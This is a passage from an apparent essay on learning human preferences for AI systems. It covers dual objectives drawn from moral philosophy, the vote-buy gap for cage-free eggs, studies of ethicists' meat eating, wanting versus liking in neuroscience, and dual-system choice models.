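Watson's valuational system is the better candidate for a second objective, since it ranks the same actions that the motivational system does. Whether it is one depends on how the person regards the losing desire. Frankfurt imagines a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt says the father has no reason to do it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. The father has "externalized" the desire, meaning he gives it no place among his priorities, however strong it is. If the video user regards her urge this way, it is a force acting on her, and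 she is best described as having one objective plus a bias. If she resembles Watson's celibate, who counts what he gives up as a loss, then she places some value on the videos, but they influence her conduct more than that value warrants. The extra influence could still be a bias, but the desire gives her some reason to watch, and an assistant would be wrong to ignore it.

One could ask her whether, if reading and watching videos were otherwise equal one evening, feeling drawn to the videos would be any reason to watch them. If she says yes, she hasn't externalized the desire. If she says no, her answer is harder to interpret. Frankfurt would accept it, because he thinks people determine which desires are their own by accepting or rejecting them. Sayre-McCord and Smith would say that she can be wrong about herself, and that a desire this durable may be hers whether or not she admits it.

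## Personal and ethical preferences: the moral case for two objectives

So far, the video user's choices have affected only her. Suppose she now has a neighbor behind a thin wall and likes to play her videos through a loudspeaker. She may think she ought to use headphones but keep using the loudspeaker. Several economists and philosophers have argued that conduct and judgment in such a case may express two different rankings of the options, rather than a single ranking that the person fails to follow, because people choose mostly by their own interests but can judge by everyone's.

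### Harsanyi's impartial average

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by the economist John Harsanyi (1955), gave this idea a mathematical form. Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences, which guide most choices, from the ethical preferences the same person has when taking an impartial view. He calls them personal and moral preferences in a later essay, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). Personal preferences need not be selfish, but most people give more weight to themselves, their families and their friends than to strangers. Moral preferences, by definition, give everyone's interests the same weight. They guide a person's thinking in the "possibly very rare" moments when he forces himself to be impartial, and may have little influence on his everyday behavior.

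To get from impartiality to a formula, Harsanyi imagines someone comparing two societies, one capitalist and one socialist, as if he had an equal chance of ending up in any position in either. A rational person in that situation would maximize expected utility. With $n$ people, each with a utility function $U_j$, that is the average of everyone's utilities:

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j(x)$$

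The user and her neighbor can serve as a society of two. Her utilities below already include whatever concern she has for him.

| | Her utility | His utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Headphones | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The user personally prefers the loudspeaker, by 6 to 5. If she had to choose without knowing which side of the wall she would live on, she would choose headphones, by 5.5 to 3.5. Her utility plus $\lambda$ times his gives her personal preferences at $\lambda = 0$ and her ethical ones at $\lambda = 1$, and the preferred option changes at $\lambda = 0.2$. Someone who used $\lambda = 0.5$ both to act and to judge would put on headphones, say that headphones were better, and have a single reward. The user has two objectives if she acts on a $\lambda$ below 0.2 and judges by a $\lambda$ of 1, and the difference is more than a mistake.

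Harsanyi also derived the formula without the imagined lottery. He assumed that each person's own preferences, and the moral judge's, are consistent in the way decision theory requires. He also assumed that the judge morally prefers one option to another whenever somebody personally prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The judge must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights. If he treats everyone alike, the weights are equal.

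Both derivations require utilities that we can add across people. Harsanyi thinks we compare them by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and assuming that people react much alike once we allow for such differences. He concedes that no observation could test this assumption directly. The averaging is also controversial. John Rawls, the political philosopher, used a very similar thought experiment but judged societies by how their worst-off members fare, which Harsanyi considers a technical mistake. In the example both rules favor headphones, since the worse-off person gets 5 with headphones and 1 with the loudspeaker. A person could therefore have an impartial ranking even if Harsanyi had its formula wrong.

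For reward learning, the larger gap in his argument is that he defines moral preferences without showing how often people's verdicts express them. He says a statement stops being a moral judgment if the speaker's own interests unduly influence it. When the user says headphones would be better, she may be thinking of her neighbor's sleep or worrying that he will complain to the landlord.

### Sen's ranking of rankings

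The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought two rankings were better than one but still too few. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarize what he thinks should be done and describe what he actually chooses. Sen says someone with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool".

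Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Suppose the user switches to headphones. If she does so because the thought of her neighbor lying awake spoils her evening, she acts from sympathy, which Sen regards as egoistic in a way, since her neighbor's welfare affects her own. If the thought would not bother her but she believes that keeping him awake is wrong, she acts from commitment, and she may knowingly leave herself worse off. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the two motives differ in her reason for acting, not in how much welfare she expects. Her conduct is the same either way, so no one could tell from a log of evenings with headphones which motive she had.

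A single reward can include both motives, with one term for the neighbor's sleep and another for not wronging him by keeping him awake. But a system that learns this reward from her conduct can't treat it as a measure of what is good for her. If she gives a tenth of her income to charity because she thinks she should, an assistant would be wrong to infer that giving makes her life go better.

According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (Understanding Society, 2012), Sen thought that Harsanyi's two orderings provide no basis for choosing when they conflict. He proposed that people also rank their possible orderings. Suppose the user can play her videos aloud, use headphones or sit in silence. Here are three ways she might order these options.

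| Possible ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort first | Aloud | Headphones | Silence |
| Considerate | Headphones | Aloud | Silence |
| Self-denying | Silence | Headphones | Aloud |

She might think it morally best to have the self-denying ranking, next best to have the considerate one, and worst to put comfort first. She can then say that becoming considerate would be an improvement even if she never becomes self-denying, which she couldn't express with only her actual ranking and an ideal one. This moral ordering resembles a second-order desire, except that it orders whole rankings and its standard is moral. It also makes the learner's task much harder. Three options allow six strict rankings, which can themselves be ordered in 720 ways, but the learner can infer from her choices at most the one ranking she acts on.

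### Voting against one's own eggs

The philosopher Mark Sagoff described the division as one between consumer and citizen. As a consumer, a person pursues what she wants for herself, and as a citizen she judges what her community ought to do. Eggs offer a good test of this idea because some places have voted on how farmers may keep hens. *Why don't people vote like they shop*, by the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, reports that 63 percent of California voters supported a ban on small cages in 2008, when 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought came from hens kept in such cages. NC State (2022) puts cage-free eggs at 14 percent of the state's egg consumption, a higher share than Lusk's figure implies but still far below the vote. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite a price premium for cage-free eggs of about a dollar a dozen, or 56 percent, in a national sample of supermarkets.

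These totals could mislead because voters and shoppers are not all the same people. A vegan, for example, can vote for the ban and never buy an egg. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) therefore observed both acts in the same people, using real food and real money, in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. Participants first chose between a cheaper cookie made with conventional (caged) eggs, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. Then, in groups of roughly five or fifty, they voted on whether to ban the conventional cookie for everyone in the group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options. About 80 percent of those who had picked the conventional cookie voted to ban it.

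In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk reviews the explanations that the team tested. One was that some participants may not have known which cookie contained which eggs, and the team found a little support for this. But even with clear information, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points above the cage-free cookie's market share. The ban also affected what people bought. Depending on the version of the experiment, 22 to 43 percent of those who had bought cookies bought none after it. The team was left with the possibility that people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote, which it called "perhaps not intellectually satisfying". The team reached this explanation by elimination, so it could be wrong if they overlooked an alternative.

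### One utility behind the vote and the purchase

A defender of the single-reward assumption can reply that a vote and a purchase are different choices, with different costs and different effects on others. Let $p$ be the extra price of a cage-free purchase, and let $h$ be the value, in money, that a shopper places on better conditions for the hens behind that purchase. She buys cage-free if $h > p$. A ban covering $N$ shoppers costs her the same $p$ but helps $N$ times as many hens, so she votes for it if

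$$N h > p$$

The chance that her vote decides the result multiplies both sides, so it cancels. If $p$ is a dollar and $h$ is ten cents, she buys the conventional eggs. The same utility function leads her to vote for a ban covering fifty shoppers, because she values its effect on the hens at five dollars and it costs her one.

This version works only if she cares very little about the other shoppers. The ban costs each of the other 49 a dollar too, and if she counted each of those dollars as worth more than about eight cents, she would vote no, unless she supposed that most of them were also glad of the ban. This version also predicts that the gap between votes and purchases grows with the group, since in a group of five the ban would be worth only fifty cents to her and she would vote against it. Paul and colleagues instead found a larger gap in the small groups. Their finding also counts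 against the theory that people vote to express themselves when a single vote is unlikely to matter, which likewise predicts a larger gap in large groups.

Neither difficulty refutes the single utility, because a shopper with an $h$ of fifty cents would buy conventional eggs and vote for the ban in groups of either size. Any yes vote from a buyer of conventional eggs fits some value of $h$ between $p/N$ and $p$. With ten million shoppers and a dollar's premium, the lower limit is a hundred-thousandth of a cent. Collecting more ballots and receipts would therefore not help, and neither would varying only the price of the vote. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey that asked residents of California, Massachusetts and Nevada how much they would have to save on eggs before they voted to lift their state's ban. Their answers measure how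 much the ban is worth to them as voters, but even a large value is compatible with a very small $h$ in the shop.

A more useful test would compare two responses to the same act. Researchers could let a participant vote on a ban that applied only to her. With $N = 1$, the conditions for buying and for voting are identical, so a single utility predicts that her vote will match her purchases, apart from noise. Researchers could also ask a shopper which of two cartons she should buy, all things considered, and then watch which one she buys. A consistent mismatch in either test would have to come from a bias or a second objective. That objective need not be moral, since people also like to put temptations out of their own reach.

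### What ethicists think and eat

Philosophers' views and habits on eating meat come closer to this kind of test, because the verdict and the conduct concern the same act. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed professors in five American states in 2009. Of the 980 they contacted, 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The professors first rated actions on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own behavior. The online version had no back button, so those respondents couldn't go back and change their ratings to match their behavior.

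| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Meals with it per week, on average | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Said they never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in what the groups had eaten the evening before was only marginally significant. Harsanyi's theory suggests the opposite pattern, in which people's personal preferences differ widely but their moral preferences are nearly the same if they agree on the facts. He could answer that the professors disagree about what animals feel. He also doesn't specify whether his average over the members of society includes cows.

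The professors' verdicts were related to their conduct. Of those who rated eating meat as bad, 27 percent had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47 percent of the rest. None of the twelve who gave the worst possible rating had. Much of this relationship may come from people who have given up meat entirely. Overcoming Bias' *Meat Philosophy* quotes a passage from the survey's results that reports little or no relationship among those who still eat some. The true gap between verdicts and conduct may also be wider than the table suggests, because the professors seem to have overstated how well they behave. Among those who said they ate meat once a week, 21 percent had eaten it the evening before; if their reports were accurate, at most 14 percent would have. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students. Of 122 who claimed to answer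 every student email and had received all three test messages, only 31 percent had answered all three.

Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on the great majority of issues, but they held stricter views on vegetarianism and reported eating accordingly. Students' moral judgments also seem to affect what they eat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then examined campus dining receipts rather than relying on self-reports. *Yep, It Replicates!* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) reports that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28 to 25 percent in the group that studied meat. Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat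 After Studying Meat Ethics* describes a later study of 730 students, in which 34 percent of those who answered a follow-up questionnaire pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat. Meat still appeared in 32 percent of the pledgers' larger purchases, compared with 47 percent for those who made no pledge.

So moral verdicts have some influence on conduct, but less than they would if people simply acted on them. A defender of a single reward can also explain this, because an act can be morally bad without being worse, all things considered. A professor may believe that eating meat is wrong, count that against it, and still think the steak is worth having. To rule this out, Schwitzgebel and Rust would have had to ask the professors what they should have eaten, given everything they cared about.

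### Aiming for the moral middle

In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2018) offers another explanation. He proposes that most people aim to be about as morally good as their peers, rather than to meet a fixed standard. His example is Max, an ethics professor who convinces himself that eating meat is wrong, rebuts his students' objections, and then has a cheeseburger in the cafeteria. Most of Max's colleagues, friends and family eat meat. If he aims to be as good as they are, his discovery lowers his opinion of everyone, himself included, but gives him no reason to stop eating meat.

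Some of the evidence comes from Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators tested signs against theft. Only 1.7 percent of visitors took wood when a sign asked them not to, but 8 percent did when the sign said that many past visitors had taken some. Schwitzgebel notes that the other 92 percent may have been following an absolute rule against stealing. He also warns that many studies in this area found small effects or may not replicate, and he presents his thesis only as a conjecture.

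Many people would say that they aim higher than the middle, and people tend to rate themselves as morally above average. Schwitzgebel compares them to a student who says she is aiming for a B+. If she were, she would work harder after a C+ and ease off after an A. If a C+ disappoints her but she studies no harder, she was only hoping for a better grade. This reply infers people's aims from their conduct, which is the inference in dispute. Max could be aiming to do right and failing out of weakness. But the two accounts make different predictions. If Max follows his peers, he should eat less meat when they do, whereas a weakness for cheeseburgers gives no reason to expect that.

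If Schwitzgebel is right, more data on conduct would make an estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the person's moral verdict. Suppose Max thinks he should never eat meat but eats it at four dinners in ten because his colleagues do. An estimate of his rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points after ten dinners and about 1.5 points after a thousand, but the estimate is still close to 40 percent. If he then moves to a department where people eat meat at one dinner in ten, and he does the same, the estimated reward for meat over a meatless dinner falls from $-0.41$ to $-2.20$ under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$. A system that ignored his colleagues would infer that his tastes had changed, although his verdict and his aim have not. A system that also recorded what his colleagues ate could predict his dinners well in both departments, but still would not learn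 from them that he thinks eating meat is wrong.

Whether Max has two objectives depends on what he thinks of following his peers. He might say it is only fair to give up no more than they do. Schwitzgebel rejects this as a full excuse, because some acts are wrong however many people do them. But he allows that a person who accepts some blame can knowingly and reasonably choose to be morally mediocre, much as one can settle for mediocre coffee when good coffee costs too much. If Max has made that choice after reflection, his reflective endorsement supports his conduct, even though he still believes that eating meat is wrong. An assistant that canceled his cheeseburger because of his lecture would enforce a moral judgment that he sincerely holds but has decided not to live by.

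## Automatic and deliberate processes: when two systems produce one choice

Max, the ethics professor, may have settled for moral mediocrity after long reflection, or he may have bought the cheeseburger because he was hungry and it smelled good. Dual-process theories in psychology allow for both in the same person, because they claim that fast, automatic processes (system 1) and slow, deliberate ones (system 2) jointly produce behavior. If people usually act quickly but take their time when judging, system 1 will have more influence on their conduct and system 2 on their judgments. Even then, a person has two objectives only if the systems favor different things, and some of the best-known evidence for two systems doesn't show that they do.

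### Two ways to answer a question

Dual-process theories differ over how automatic and deliberate processes combine. In some, both work in parallel and one determines the choice. In others, including the one Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, automatic processes supply a default response, which stands unless deliberate reasoning intervenes.

Psychologists have often tested these theories with reasoning problems. *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control* describes experiments on belief bias in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. "All birds have wings, all crows are birds, so all crows have wings" is easy to judge because the argument is valid and its conclusion is believable. People have more trouble when a valid argument has an absurd conclusion, such as "all apples are meat products". On the usual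 interpretation, slow thinking checks the logic while fast thinking makes believable conclusions feel acceptable.

Someone who rejects a valid argument because its conclusion sounds silly still wants to judge it correctly, and would probably change her answer if a friend pointed out the mistake. She has one objective and two ways of pursuing it, one less reliable than the other. A reward-learning model would represent this as one reward with a systematic bias. Evidence for two objectives has to come from motivation, where a person or animal might pursue one thing but enjoy or approve of another.

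### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge came across such evidence in rats in the 1980s, when most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount the experiments in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they reacted normally to a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing more signs of liking it.

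Robinson and Berridge call this pull toward rewards and the cues that predict them "wanting," in quotation marks. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes it from ordinary desire, which has a goal the person can state. The pull can operate without the person noticing. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Some people with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, show the opposite pattern. They are apathetic toward sugar and milkshakes but rate them normally when they taste them.

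According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to drug cues for months or years. Their "wanting" for the drug grows while their liking for it stays the same or declines. The theory applies only to vulnerable people, and many drug users never become addicted. Among people who try heroin, for example, 25 to 40 percent become addicted.

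In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) used a laser to activate neurons in rats' amygdalas whenever the rats came within two centimeters of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. The amygdala helps give stimuli their motivational significance. These rats received about 14 shocks per session, compared with fewer than 2 for control rats, and they climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the laser was off, their contacts with the rod fell to less than a quarter of the earlier level. Enjoyment of the stimulation does not seem to explain the attraction, because roughly 40 percent of the rats made no effort to switch on the laser by itself, and they were nearly as attracted to the rod as the others. A reward-learning algorithm trained only on these rats' choices would infer that they liked shocks.

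Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defends a more unified view, in which the same specification of a reward makes an animal work for it and produces the emotion when it arrives. This would be efficient, because genes would only have to specify each goal once. His argument gives a good reason to expect wanting and liking to agree most of the time, but it doesn't explain why a rat would climb over a barrier to reach a shock. However, the clearest cases in which wanting and liking diverge involve lasers, brain damage or drugs, so they don't show how often the two diverge in someone choosing between a video and a book.

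Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, suggests that wanting and liking may separate fairly often. Liking depends on small, fragile brain circuits and wanting on large, robust ones, which may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. This separation makes liking harder to infer from conduct. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* notes that how much an animal voluntarily eats depends on its motivation as well as its pleasure, which is why researchers put the taste directly into its mouth. An app has no equivalent test. It records that a user opened another video, which is evidence that she wanted it but only indirect evidence that she liked it.

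Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses this research to argue that a single preference ordering is too crude to describe what people value. He also cites a task in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Many three-year-olds understand the rule and still point at the tray with more treats. It would be absurd to infer that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala proposes, as a preliminary conjecture, that a system learning human values should focus on what people like and discount what they only want. This approach would help with compulsions, but liking can also conflict with a person's judgment. For example, a dieter may like donuts and still think she should not eat them.

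### Approving as a third signal

In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011), the writer Scott Alexander gives everyday examples in which how much people want something doesn't match how much they like it. People who crave popcorn at the movies may not want it at a car dealership, although they would like it equally in both places. A beginning golfer may hate most of his rounds but keep playing because of an occasional good hole. A reader may stay with a mediocre book because finding a better one would take a few minutes of effort. Alexander thinks the language of preference is not very useful in such cases.

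The same year, he added a third category, approving, for desires and actions that fit a person's picture of who she should be. Each of the three can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Most of the examples below are his.

| Wanting | Liking | Approving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Time with someone you love |
| Yes | Yes | No | Heroin, for a user who enjoys it but wishes he weren't addicted |
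| Yes | No | Yes | A sport that a player practices daily and thinks worthwhile, though every missed shot makes him angry |
| Yes | No | No | Morning coffee, for someone who no longer enjoys it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Nonfiction that a reader enjoys but can rarely bring herself to open |
| No | Yes | No | Heroin, for someone who has never tried it but would enjoy it |
| No | No | Yes | Volunteering at a soup kitchen, for someone who finds it dull |
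| No | No | No | Torture |

The video user's conduct mostly reflects what she wants, and her morning answers reflect what she approves of. If she enjoys the videos, her evenings resemble the second row, and she would lose some pleasure by watching less. If she doesn't, they resemble the fourth row, and she would lose very little. An app could ask her each morning how much she enjoyed the evening as well as which evening would have been better, but it would still need a rule for combining both answers with her conduct.

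Alexander's explanation of why people often approve of things they don't do fits a single reward well. He thinks approving of an action is mildly rewarding, which is enough to control actions that take almost no effort. Announcing that you will learn Swahili is easy, for example, but studying it is hard. Suppose the video user gets 1 unit of reward from approval, saying "reading" takes no effort, and the effort of starting a book subtracts 3 units. If nothing else affects the reward, it leads her to say "reading" every morning and not to read at night. Her answer reflects only one part of the reward, so a learner that treats it as a report of the total will find that it conflicts with her conduct.

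Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further and treats approval as a separate drive, like hunger and the avoidance of pain. In his account, the brain produces a reward signal when other people seem pleased with us. It also does this when we only imagine them watching, so we take pride in following a norm even when we're alone. He thinks most of the desires we want to have are ones that would impress our friends and idols if they could read our minds. If he is right, the user's respect for reading comes from the same reward system as her urge to watch videos and has no special connection with reason. Her verdict might also change if she had different friends. But Byrnes's account is a conjecture about the brain, and it covers so much, including saving up for a car, that it's hard to say what would count against it.

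### A donut today and kale tomorrow

To work out how two systems would affect reward learning, we need a model of how they produce a choice. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) models a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1's reward function $r_1$ gives the donut 1 and the smoothie 0, while system 2's reward function $r_2$ gives the donut $-1$ and the smoothie 1.

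System 2 makes the choice, but it pays a control cost whenever it departs from what is best according to $r_1$. If $a^*$ is that best option, here the donut, then the value of choosing $a$ is

$$V(a) = r_2(a) - \psi\,\big[r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\big]$$

The number $\psi$ (psi) sets how much it costs to give up one unit of system 1's reward. Taking the donut gives up nothing, so its value is $-1$. Taking the kale gives up 1, so its value is $1 - \psi$. Kale wins if $1 - \psi \geq -1$, which means that $\psi$ can be at most 2. (At exactly 2 the options tie.)

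Now suppose the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow. Each system discounts rewards that are a day away, multiplying them by $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_2$, and $\gamma_1$ is smaller because system 1 gives less weight to the future. The donut is then worth $-\gamma_2$ and the kale $\gamma_2 - \psi\gamma_1$, so kale wins if

$$\psi \leq \frac{2\gamma_2}{\gamma_1}$$

With $\gamma_2 = 0.99$ and $\gamma_1 = 0.6$, the limit is 3.3. For a dieter whose $\psi$ is 3, the results are as follows.

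| When she will eat | Value of donut | Value of kale | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $-1$ | $1 - 3 = -2$ | Donut |
| Tomorrow | $-0.99$ | $0.99 - 3(0.6) = -0.81$ | Kale |

She eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow, but she would change the order when it arrived if she could. The delay makes kale slightly less valuable to system 2, but it makes resisting the donut much easier. If both systems discounted at the same rate, both limits would be 2 and she would never reverse a plan, so reversals in this model require different discount rates as well as different rewards.

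For a single choice, the formula is equivalent to the rule that conduct follows a weighted mixture of two objectives. The term $\psi r_1(a^*)$ is the same for both options, so maximizing $V$ is the same as maximizing $r_2 + \psi r_1$, which gives system 1's reward a weight of $w = \psi/(1+\psi)$. The dieter chooses the donut whenever $w$ is above two thirds. If $\psi = 3$, $w$ is 0.75 for a snack now and about 0.65 for a snack tomorrow. A designer who estimated a fixed $w$ from her lunches would therefore mispredict her advance orders, even though neither her $\psi$ nor her two rewards changed.

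A defender of the single reward can describe the same arithmetic by saying that the dieter cares about both taste and health, values the taste of a donut at 3, and discounts taste more steeply than health. Economists also explain such reversals by present bias, without a second system. Peysakhovich sees two advantages in his two-system model. It covers choices that don't involve timing, such as those about risk, altruism and morality, where he thinks the two systems also evaluate options differently. And it gives a consistent standard for whether an intervention helped, whereas models of present bias leave open whether to judge by the person's earlier or later preferences. But he gets that standard only by assuming that system 2's reward is the person's true one.

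### What an algorithm learns from the dieter's path

Plans with several steps require another assumption, because what system 1 gives up at one step depends on what would have happened afterwards. Peysakhovich considers a naive and a sophisticated system 1. Suppose the dieter has to cross a street and then enter a bakery to get a donut, and that she would turn back at the bakery door. In the sophisticated version, staying on her own side of the street counts as giving up nothing, because she wasn't going to get a donut anyway. In the naive version, it counts as giving up a donut, because the loss is calculated as if system 1 would have gotten its way from then on.

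He tested both versions in a simulated grid where an agent can move up, down, left or right. The simulation ends when the agent reaches a donut or a kale smoothie. The rewards and discount rates are the ones above, but $\psi$ is 5. Someone with that $\psi$ would choose the donut for today and for tomorrow but kale for the day after, since the limit two days ahead is $2(0.99/0.6)^2$, or about 5.4. Similarly, an agent that starts close to the donut in the grid takes it. An agent that starts from the corner walks around the donut to the kale, by a longer route than necessary. The sophisticated agent passes one step away from the donut, while the naive agent stays much farther from it.

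Peysakhovich then generated 50 noisy paths for each kind of agent and ran three inference algorithms on them. One assumed a single reward, another assumed a naive system 1, and the third assumed a sophisticated system 1.

| The algorithm assumes | Paths of the naive agent | Paths of the sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| A single reward | Wrong: the agent likes donuts | Wrong: the agent likes donuts |
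| Two systems, naive system 1 | Correct: only system 1 likes donuts | Wrong |
| Two systems, sophisticated system 1 | Puts the preferences in the right order | Correct: only system 1 likes donuts |

The single-reward algorithm fails because it infers from agents eating the donut when they start near it that the donut has positive value to them. If a designer were then deciding whether to bring the agent a donut or nothing, the algorithm would recommend the donut. By system 2's reward, a donut is worth $-1$, so the agent would be better off with nothing. But if nothing is worth 0 to both systems, refusing the donut would take 5 units of control, so the agent would eat it, which would seem to confirm the algorithm's mistaken recommendation.

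The experiment shows clearly what can go wrong, but it is a weak guide to how well two-system inference would work on people. Peysakhovich simulated all the data from his own model and gave every algorithm the true discount rates. He supplied the rates to show that single-reward inference fails even with that advantage, but this also removed one of the harder unknowns for the two-system algorithms. With real people, a designer would have to estimate the discount rates and would not know whether system 1 was naive, sophisticated or neither. Assuming the wrong kind of foresight seems to matter a lot, since the one two-system algorithm that did so failed, doing no better than an algorithm that assumed a single reward.

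### Traces of two systems in choices

Peysakhovich's agent compromises every time it chooses. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, use a simpler rule and ask whether choices alone could reveal it. With probability $\alpha$, the deliberate system takes control and picks the best option on the menu $S$. Otherwise the automatic system picks at random, in proportion to a weight $w(x)$ that reflects how attractive, familiar or noticeable each option is. (This $w$ attaches to an option and is not the weight on an objective.) The probability of choosing $x$ is

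$$\rho(x,S) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} w(y)} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is best in } S]$$

The last factor is 1 if $x$ is the deliberate system's favorite on the menu and 0 otherwise. Without that term, the formula is the Boltzmann model again, with $w(x)$ in place of the exponential of the reward.

Two options are not enough to tell these models apart. The video user might read on two evenings in ten because a deliberate system that favors reading makes the choice on a fifth of her evenings, or because she has a single noisy reward that favors videos. Adding a third option helps because the models predict that it will replace different choices. In the Boltzmann model, the new option replaces existing choices in proportion to their frequency, so the odds of reading against videos stay the same. In the two-system model, a new option that the deliberate system ranks below reading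 replaces only automatic choices, so the odds of reading against videos rise.

One of Masatlioglu and Vu's examples shows how large the effect can be. A user can read, watch videos, play games or watch a series, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The user's deliberate system ranks reading first, while the automatic system gives reading a weight of 0.1 and each of the other activities a weight of 0.3.

| Menu | Reading | Each of the others |
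|---|---|---|
| Reading and one other option | 40% | 60% |
| Reading and two others | 31% | 34% |
| All four | 28% | 24% |

Reading is chosen least often from every menu of two or three options that includes it, but most often from the full menu. A designer who saw only the smaller menus would conclude that the person likes reading least, although the person picks it whenever she deliberates. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that, if the model is true, choices from menus of two and three options are enough to recover $\alpha$, the deliberate ranking and the automatic weights. They also give five conditions that a person's choice probabilities satisfy if and only if the model fits them, so data can refute the model.

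This makes dual-system choice observably different from choice with a single reward and Boltzmann noise, but the difference doesn't show that the two systems have different objectives. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula describes someone who, with probability $\alpha$, remembers her past experience of the options and chooses the best, and otherwise picks at random according to the weights. She could have a single objective and choose randomly only when her memory fails.

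Masatlioglu and Vu's main application to data also calls for caution about the labels. In an experiment from 2000, 88 people chose between sums in Dutch guilders: 7 in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks or 10 in seven weeks. The two-system model fit the choices from the six possible pairs with an adjusted $R^2$ (a measure of fit that approaches 1) of 0.95. The standard Boltzmann-type model reached 0.45, and the best of the other common models reached 0.89 with twice as many free parameters. But Masatlioglu and Vu supplied the deliberate ranking themselves, and it puts the smallest, earliest payment first. The automatic weights, which they estimated, are highest for the largest, latest payment. The "deliberate" system in the fitted model is therefore the impatient one, whereas in the dieter's case it is the patient one. The data also pool 88 people who each chose once from every pair,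 so a mixture of impatient and patient people might produce much the same pattern as a mixture of two systems in each person.

### Is system 2's reward the person's true reward?

Nothing in Peysakhovich's formulas identifies $r_2$ with what the dieter endorses. The label "deliberate" suggests that the two are the same, because we expect people to endorse what they have thought about. Critics of dual-process theory have disputed the division between automatic and deliberate processes that gives the label its meaning.

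Dual-process theorists commonly assume that conscious, effortful, intentional and controllable thinking go together, and that their opposites do too. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) repeat their argument from earlier that year that psychologists should abandon this division. They say that no one has shown these features to be correlated, that there are good reasons to think they aren't, and that the features themselves are incoherent. One of their examples, which *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* discusses, is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind first, although the answer is five. That first answer is uncontrollable because people can't prevent it, but it is also intentional because it occurs only to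 those who are trying to solve the problem.

Five dual-process theorists, including Evans and Stanovich, answered that their theory needs only one defining feature and that the critics were attacking an outdated version. Melnikoff and Bargh objected that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else can't predict anything, and quoted recent work in which several of the five described automatic thinking as fast and undemanding. This matters for reward learning because a designer who counts quick taps as system 1 and slow, typed answers as system 2 is relying on the disputed correlations.

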